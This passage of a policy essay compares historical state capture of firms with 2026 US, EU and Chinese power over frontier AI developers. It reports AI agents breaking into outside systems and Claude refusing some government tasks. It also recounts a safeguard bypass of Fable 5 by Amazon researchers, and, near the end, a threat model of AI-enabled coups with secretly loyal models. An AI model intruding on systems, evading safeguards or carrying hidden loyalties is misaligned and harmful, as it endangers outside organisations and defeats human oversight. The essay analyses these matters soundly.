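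Other agencies still regulate the same companies. Data security rules in force since August require companies that handle "important data" (data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy) to carry out a risk assessment every year. The CAC issued the rules jointly with the industry and public security ministries, according to Mondaq's *China Newsletter* (2026).

In October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls would cover the core technology of models that were trained on important data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.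 Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed export registration for models by 23 October, a week after the proposal.

A Chinese developer therefore needs the CAC's approval to offer its products to the public at home, and may need the Commerce Ministry's approval to release its technology abroad. If one agency refuses, the developer cannot turn to the other, because they control different markets. The two agencies can still make conflicting demands, which only the party leadership can resolve.

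### Russia before the attack on Yukos

In Russia in the 1990s, the state was the weakened party. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it could not reliably collect taxes, enforce contracts or pay its police. The sociologist Vadim Volkov describes in *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002) how criminal groups, moonlighting police officers and private security firms sold protection and collected debts, work that courts and police would normally do. The largest businesses hired their own security staff. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned a bank and a television channel, employed a former deputy head of the KGB, the Soviet security service.

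Business owners also took over the sale of state property. In 1995 the government, short of cash, borrowed from banks against its shares in large companies and let the banks organise the auctions. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, organised the Yukos auction, and companies linked to the bank acquired 78 percent of the oil producer for a little over $300 million. The bankers helped finance President Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and one of them, Vladimir Potanin, then became first deputy prime minister. In Russia private owners had the money and wanted the work, whereas in old France poor relief had passed to the king's agents.

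### Who got the oil

By 2003 Yukos was producing about a fifth of Russia's oil. It was merging with a competitor, Sibneft, and talking to American companies about selling them a large stake. Khodorkovsky funded several political parties, and at a televised meeting in February he spoke to President Vladimir Putin about corruption at a state oil company. Prosecutors arrested his partner Platon Lebedev in July and Khodorkovsky himself in October.

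The tax authorities then demanded back taxes that eventually exceeded $25 billion. In December 2004 the government auctioned Yukos's largest production unit, Yuganskneftegaz. A little-known company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. Rosneft's chairman, Igor Sechin, was also deputy head of Putin's administration. Gazprom, the state gas company, bought Sibneft in 2005, and Rosneft acquired most of what remained of Yukos in 2007.

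State-controlled companies produced about a sixth of Russia's oil in 2003 and about 40 percent in 2007, counting companies under regional governments. Their share passed half in 2013, when Rosneft bought TNK-BP, a large private producer.

Most of this power went to a company, not a regulator. The energy ministry gained little, and in March 2004 Putin merged it into a larger ministry for industry. The Finance Ministry gained more. Yukos and its allies in parliament had resisted higher oil taxes, but parliament passed increases in 2004, and other producers paid them without the state attacking their property. By 2016 Rosneft was powerful enough to threaten ministers. Alexei Ulyukaev, the economy minister, had objected to its purchase of another oil company, Bashneft. Security officers arrested him at Rosneft's headquarters with a case containing $2 million, which he said he had thought was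 a gift of wine. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison for bribery.

### Public interest or political control?

Both governments had lawful reasons to act. In China, Alibaba's exclusive deals restricted merchants and competitors, and in 2023 a Beijing court ordered the company to pay its competitor JD.com 1 billion yuan over the practice. Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried nearly all the risk, which resembles the US mortgage business that failed before 2008. China had published a draft revision of its competition law in January 2020, months before Ma's speech. American and European authorities were investigating large technology companies for similar conduct.

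The evidence for political control is mainly the timing and what the state took. Regulators had tolerated exclusive deals and Ant's lending for years, then acted within days of a speech that embarrassed them. In April 2021 a state company backed by a CAC-controlled fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a board seat, which is hard to explain as a remedy for a monopoly. Many Western experts saw the campaign as an assault on private business, according to Guarini Global's *High Wire*, a notice for one of Zhang's talks. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' summary of Zhang's own findings, private companies retreated, the state advanced, and investors moved from consumer services to technologies important for competition with the United States.

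These motives can coexist, because an official can use a real offence for a political end. Either could explain why Xi reportedly ordered Ant's listing stopped, since he may have worried about both bank losses and a disrespectful billionaire. Zhang's theory predicts long tolerance followed by sudden severity even if nobody at the top had a settled plan to weaken private firms, but it explains the board seats less easily.

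The tax claims against Yukos had some basis, because it had sold oil through shell companies in low-tax regions of Russia. But Sibneft had used similar schemes, and its owners sold it to Gazprom for $13 billion. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Yukos's rights to a fair hearing and to its property, but it did not find proof of political motives. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia had mainly aimed to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. The tribunal had the stronger argument about the later stages, because a government that only wanted its taxes would have had little reason to sell the main production unit to an unknown bidder and then transfer it to a state company.

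### Which gains lasted

The ruler's role is clearer in China than in Russia. Xi reportedly gave the order, and in December 2020 a party economic conference publicly called for action against monopolies and the "disorderly expansion of capital". Putin denied directing the case against Yukos and said in June 2004 that the government had no interest in bankrupting the company. Few observers believed him, since Sechin could hardly have taken Yukos's main asset against Putin's wishes.

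No domestic court stopped either government. Alibaba had 60 days to appeal but accepted its fine almost at once, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021). Didi also said it fully accepted the decision against it, as Pan and Feng reported in *China* (2022). Yukos fought and repeatedly lost in Russian courts. Foreign courts made the attack on Yukos harder for Russia but did not reverse it. A judge in Texas temporarily barred Gazprom and its Western lenders from the 2004 auction, which may have helped Rosneft by removing Gazprom, the favourite. The Hague tribunal awarded Yukos's shareholders $50 billion, but Russia has refused to pay.

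The agencies kept only the powers their rulers let them keep. China's central bank had won supervision of financial holding companies, the form it wanted Ant to take, but a reorganisation in 2023 gave it to a new financial regulator. In Russia, Putin removed the Prosecutor General, Vladimir Ustinov, in 2006 and the next year moved most of the office's investigators into a largely separate committee. Ustinov had close ties to Sechin, and many Russians thought Putin wanted to stop the two from becoming too powerful together. SAMR kept its higher-ranking bureau and its power to impose larger fines, although it has not imposed a fine as large as Alibaba's since.

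The CAC has kept more power than any of the other agencies. AI companies have to return to it whenever they launch a new service, whereas Russian prosecutors needed a new target once Yukos was gone. It has also remained useful to Xi because he wants control of online content whether or not he is trying to encourage growth. Even so, the 2023 reorganisation moved its work on planning the digital economy to a new National Data Administration under the economic planning agency.

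## Who has power over frontier AI developers in 2026

In China, an AI company needs one regulator's approval before it can offer a model to the public. No law written for AI gave an American agency that power in 2026. The federal bodies that pressured frontier developers relied instead on laws about exports, military purchasing and unfair business practices. Several states had passed AI laws, and the White House tried to override them.

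### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Its supporters tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill in the autumn, but failed again.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of this with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

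These instructions bind only federal agencies, so a state law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and the fines are small for companies of this size.

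The developers did not act together in this fight. Anthropic endorsed the California bill, while OpenAI and Meta argued for federal rules instead.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic that autumn to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

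Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days to lift its restrictions on Claude, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also made a contradictory threat to declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

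Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company that day, even business unrelated to the military, and on 3 March he formally excluded Claude from the department's supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days.

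In the bargaining model, the department could always refuse to buy Claude, and Anthropic would lose the contract. The ban on contractors was also meant to reduce what Anthropic could earn without a deal, since firms that sell to the military also buy Claude for other work. Anthropic told the court that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut this.

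Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures at issue | The designation under that law, the ban on contractors and Trump's order to all agencies | Exclusion of Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it |
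| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, but the judges also disagreed about the facts. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Under secretary Emil Michael had written the justification for the designation. The day after the department completed it, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

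In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he also noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users and that Anthropic could build restrictions into a model through training. Lin had found that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had no access to the military version after delivery.

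Michael's email suggests that officials did not really fear sabotage, but a customer can reject a supplier's conditions for other reasons, and Lin agreed that the department could choose its own vendor. The America First Policy Institute had backed the government in court. Its response to her ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), similarly argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that other contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

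By October, both rulings were in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). The department could bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, but it could not make those contractors boycott Anthropic altogether. It still controlled its own purchases, and a court had now confirmed that it could use a security law to enforce its terms.

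### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The Commerce Department had more leverage over Anthropic than the Department of War, because its power did not depend on being a customer. In June 2026 Anthropic had two new models, Fable 5, which the public could use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, which had a limited release. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

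Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered the company to cut off Americans.

The letter did not explain the danger. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, found software vulnerabilities and produced code to demonstrate them. The *Wall Street Journal*, cited by S&P Global (2026), reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, would not confirm this to a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

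Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government had described its evidence to the company only verbally, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

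The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in Lutnick's letter:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets Commerce inform a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

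Commerce has often sent such "is informed" letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security notes. Those companies ship machines, whereas Fable 5 stays on a server while users send it questions and get answers over the internet. Three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

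Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the department might argue that access to a model might eventually give away its technology. A competitor can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules exempt the machine-readable version of a program from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the original code. The letter also applied to every foreign person in the world, while the regulation it cited concerns intelligence services in a few countries.

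An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. No court had yet decided whether access counts as an export.

Under the terms Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help the government develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He did not say what would count as a breach, and the letter gave Anthropic no right to a hearing.

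Other developers had reason to pay attention to the letter. On 2 June, ten days before it was sent, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government, because officials had asked it to. The request worked much like Japanese administrative guidance, since Commerce had just shown that it had other powers it could use. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

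Commerce's testing centre also became more important. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and reduced its emphasis on safety. A year later, Kessler cited the centre as the place where Commerce assesses the risks of frontier models. The centre tested Fable 5's improved safeguards before the model returned, and agreed with Anthropic that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre cannot block a release by itself, but developers now have a practical reason to satisfy it.

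### The president's power to dismiss regulators

The FTC was supposed to be more independent of the president than the Commerce Department. The law that created it let a president remove a commissioner only for causes such as neglect of duty. Trump nevertheless removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025, and she sued.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so any official who uses that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. In the court's view, the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases itself or sues on behalf of the United States. The court overruled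 a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, and the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause too.

The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception, but how far the exception extends is less certain. The Congressional Research Service reads a second ruling that day as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let one governor argue her case. A new AI commission could hardly claim the central bank's history, whichever reading is right.

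In Hammond and Knott's model, disagreement among overseers protects an agency, but it helps little against a president who can dismiss the agency's leaders. After the ruling, the FTC kept its powers over companies but had much less autonomy.

Congress still has some influence. It can take powers back from an agency or require a minimum number of members or a larger majority for decisions, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, observed that a president would probably veto a law reducing the agencies' powers. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. He and the dissenters also suggested that Congress might never have granted these powers if it had known that presidents would control them.

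The FTC has become more active on AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can use an investigation to force a company to hand over documents, but it would normally have to win a case or negotiate a settlement to change how the company sells a model.

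### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls and outside auditors, and to discuss standards regularly. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. If it works, private auditors will gain influence over developers, although the companies will presumably choose and pay them.

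Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August. An executive order signed the same day as the accord had directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

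The White House released few details of the charter, so outsiders know about it mainly from press reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

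The report will cover risks from AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Another question in the charter is whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. California already requires reports of some serious incidents, so the federal government is studying a kind of rule that a state has adopted.

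The reported charter does not let the force license models or fine companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had not authorised it. Who runs the force may matter more than its formal powers. None of its vice chairs comes from Commerce, whose testing centre evaluates advanced models. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, the *Washington Post* reported that intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in that work.

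### Richer companies with more to lose

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems, which gave officials new reasons to distrust them. Yet both companies were richer than ever. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion.

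Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* gives a target value of $2 trillion and an expected sale date of late 2026. The sale would be the largest in history.

This wealth affects Anthropic's position differently with each department. The Department of War's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue at the July rate. Anthropic could afford to lose it, which helps explain why Hegseth turned to the wider boycott.

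Wealth helps much less against Commerce. At the July rate, Anthropic earns nearly $180 million a day, and an order that takes its best models offline puts part of that at risk until the order ends. The loss in June was probably much smaller, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. But a company cannot stockpile access to foreign customers as Sumitomo stockpiled coal. An approaching share sale also makes delay more expensive, because investors dislike uncertainty about whether a company will be allowed to sell its main product. Anthropic had refused Hegseth and gone to court, but it complied with Lutnick's letter the same day and negotiated.

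### The European AI Office

Of these authorities, only the European Union has a law that lets a regulator order a frontier model off the market. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

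The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, oversees these duties. In the first year it could only advise and ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
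4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of 3 percent would be nearly $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in turnover, far more than California could impose for a single violation. But a developer can release a model without the Office's approval, and it can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

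There is little public record so far of the Office using its new powers. Before August 2026 it worked mostly through a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Refusing was lawful but meant Meta would have to show compliance in another way.

In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a letter from Washington. European regulators had not asked for this, and they had no power to make Anthropic restore the service. The EU's AI Office has more explicit legal authority than the US Commerce Department, but Commerce can act faster, and its power extends to the developer's staff and servers as well as its product.

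### Which bodies gained power

These bodies differ most on three of the five signs of agency power: legal authority, control of a chokepoint, and whether firms obey them against their own interest.

| Body | Legal authority | Chokepoint | Obedience | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Old law, new and untested reading | Foreign use of American models | Anthropic shut down two models; OpenAI limited a release | Rose |
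| Department of War | A court accepted a broad reading of the 2018 act | Its own contracts | Anthropic kept its two restrictions | Rose slightly |
| FTC | Largely unchanged | None | No outcome yet from its inquiry | More active, less independent |
| Congress | Unchanged | Can refuse new laws and money | Not applicable | Fell |
| States | New laws | None | Developers must publish plans and report incidents | Rose |
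| Courts | Unchanged | Can annul agency decisions | Agencies followed Lin's injunction | About the same |
| European AI Office | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Can order a model's withdrawal | Little evidence yet | Rose in law |

The remaining signs, staff and exclusive jurisdiction, weaken the case for Commerce. Its export bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, but may not receive that amount. S&P Global noted in July that the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A bureau that does less of its usual work while it sends letters to individual companies may be following its political leaders' priorities more than building its own power. It also lacks exclusive jurisdiction over AI developers, because the Department of War, the FTC and the intelligence agencies all have some claim on them.

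Congress lost influence mainly by not legislating. Its 99–1 vote to protect the states showed that it can still stop the White House when it wants to. But Lutnick's letter relied on a law Congress passed in 2018 for other purposes, and lawmakers from both parties could do little in July except question Kessler about it.

The presidency appears to have gained the most power. After *Slaughter*, Trump can dismiss the leaders of the FTC as easily as those of Commerce. In February, agencies began dropping Anthropic within hours of his social media post. Judge Lin later blocked his order because it punished speech, but she rejected the claim that he had no authority to give it. A future president who gave a better reason might therefore succeed. The courts and the states still limit the president's power, but no federal agency that deals with the developers clearly does.

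It is harder to say whether Commerce itself gained power. Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days after Trump promised no mandatory licensing. If he acted on his own judgement, the department had autonomy for about two weeks. If the White House directed him, as Jassy's reported warning might suggest, the department was only carrying out a White House decision. Kessler's testimony does not settle this, because the government's "own evaluation" could have come before or after a decision at the White House. In October Trump put the intelligence director in charge of AI policy and gave no leading role to Commerce, the department with the most effective power over developers.

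## Does the historical mechanism apply to AI developers?

MITI rose in Japan under four conditions. The army no longer competed with it for control of the firms, the ministry kept its staff and legal authority, it could refuse firms foreign currency, and they had almost no other way to get it. American agencies that dealt with AI developers in 2026 clearly met only one of these conditions, since they could withhold some things that developers need, though often on disputed legal grounds. Proposed government-led AI projects would supply some of the others.

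### Rivals and inherited powers

No body that deals with AI developers has disappeared as the Japanese army did, and several still compete for authority over them. A federal law that overrode the states' AI laws would come closest to removing a rival. Federal agencies would then no longer compete with the states, but they would gain little new power, because the states never controlled anything that developers couldn't do without.

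American agencies also inherited much less than MITI did. MITI had currency controls dating from the 1930s and officials who knew how to run them, while in June 2026 Commerce had a 2018 statute written for other purposes and a testing centre less than three years old. A 2023 order by President Biden made companies tell the government before training a very large model and share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. Even while it applied, companies decided which tests to run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

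South Korea's Economic Planning Board was also new when it gained control over industry, but no American body that deals with AI has anything like its power over the budget and foreign loans.

### Chips, releases, contracts and clearances

| Chokepoint | Who could close it | Legal basis | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The president, probably through Commerce | Defense Production Act, on a disputed reading | Sue, use the chips it has, or rent computing abroad |
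| Release of a model | Commerce for foreign users; the European Commission in the EU | Export Control Reform Act, on an untested reading; EU AI Act | Sue, sell older models, or use the new one internally |
| Government contracts | Department of War and other agencies | Military purchasing law; the 2018 supply chain act | Sue, or sell to other customers |
| Security clearances | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Rules of the National Industrial Security Program | Appeal within the government, or do unclassified work |

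Chips could give an agency the most control, because so few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares their production with that of export-controlled nuclear equipment and materials. Each of those nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

To ration chips at home, a government would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950, since export controls cover only chips sent abroad. The Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it also gives the president some control over how goods are distributed. A government project might use the Act to take so many advanced chips that private developers could not train a frontier model. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly,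 as a way of putting government orders first.

The disagreement is partly about scale. An order for a tenth of the supply would be routine, but taking nearly all of it would amount to controlling the market. The Act allows such control only if the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without causing hardship. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that such a move would be contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic did not settle how far the Act reaches, because the administration apparently dropped the idea within days, according to Lawfare.

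A developer that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones, much as Sumitomo relied on its coal stocks, but it would fall behind. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, while the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2.5. At those rates, after two years the developer could match today's best model with a ninth of the computing, but its competitors would be spending about six times as much as they do today.

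Belfield also describes chips that would need a regularly renewed digital certificate and would slow down or stop without it. An agency that issued the certificates could cut off a company even after it had bought its chips. The agency's control would resemble MITI's, since Japanese firms had to return to MITI for dollars every year.

Commerce's letter of June 2026 showed how quickly an order about a model's release can work. But such orders cover only what a developer offers to other people. A company could still use the model for its own research and perhaps increase its lead. China's filing rules have the same limit.

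Government contracts give an agency little control over a company with many other customers. Such a company can be hurt more if other government contractors stop doing business with it. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warned that the department might threaten companies that kept doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the government. A cautious contractor might drop Claude in response, even if the threat were unlawful.

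Anthropic could sue, but the courts took months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during its review, although it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Anthropic could also stop supplying the department, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But the company could not enforce its limits after delivery. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude. Its remaining leverage was over future models, and the government was discussing the use of Mythos with Anthropic even while fighting the company in court.

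Security clearances affect only classified work for now. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a department that withdrew a supplier's clearance could not quickly replace that supplier with an uncleared competitor. The supplier would have little legal recourse, because American courts have mostly left the merits of clearance decisions to the executive since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

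Clearances would matter much more if the government required them for all frontier research. Belfield thinks protecting models from foreign spies could mean vetting employees' finances, restricting their travel and moving them into windowless secure rooms. Companies are not allowed to exclude non-citizens on their own, so the government would have to require some of these measures. The agency that granted the clearances could then decide who worked on frontier AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission once decided who could study reactors.

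### From several developers to one

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies to build frontier AI. It would grow in stages:

1. The governments agree on funding and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a computing centre in the United States and trains one model as a trial.
3. If this works, it repeats the process with each new generation of chips, every one or two years.
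4. Chip makers sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Private companies get them later.

Private frontier models would remain legal, but companies could not get the chips in time to train them. Belfield expects the number of frontier projects to fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. Constraining companies through their access to chips resembles MITI's use of currency, except that MITI wanted several strong firms in each industry.

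Belfield's main reason to expect a merger is cost. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and about as much power as a city of a million people. He doubted that more than a few companies could pay for this, but developers' revenue has since grown so much that cost is now a weaker reason to expect a merger. In his own judgement, the allied partnership ranks above a purely private or purely national project on most counts, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

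Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. She asks how to make a central project safer if it happens. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of a new model, and that staff have a protected way to object. The board would oversee the project once its competitors had disappeared. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a warning, because it had unusual access to the commission's secrets but mostly used its position to push for more reactors.

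Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. A single project would have more resources, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its mistakes. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would probably be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

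The authors found the other effects harder to predict. A single project might end a dangerous race between American companies, but it might also prompt China to speed up. The project would have fewer systems to protect from theft, but foreign spies would have more reason to attack it.

Forethought also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. High costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI brings in 300 and costs 100 to develop, three projects that split the revenue equally can still break even. A government worried about national security could use contracts and leave the companies separate, as the United States did in 2026.

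### Rulers who no longer need officials

In every historical case, the state needed people to carry out its orders. Even an intendant who owed his position to the French king could be lazy, sympathetic or dishonest. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because she was willing to displease a drug company. An agency's independence came partly from staff who knew things politicians did not, and who could resign or talk to a newspaper.

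Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. In 1973 President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but the public learned from the resignations that something was wrong. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on rulers. A ruler who gave his orders to AI systems trained to obey him would face no such resignations.

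This would require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military planning, which is far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They estimate that the largest AI company could have enough computing power for 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. Even the low figure is about half the US federal civilian workforce, and the copies would work day and night.

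They describe three ways this could lead to a seizure of power:

- A president installs AI systems across the government that put his instructions first and make only minimal checks on whether they are legal.
- The head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which the army later buys.
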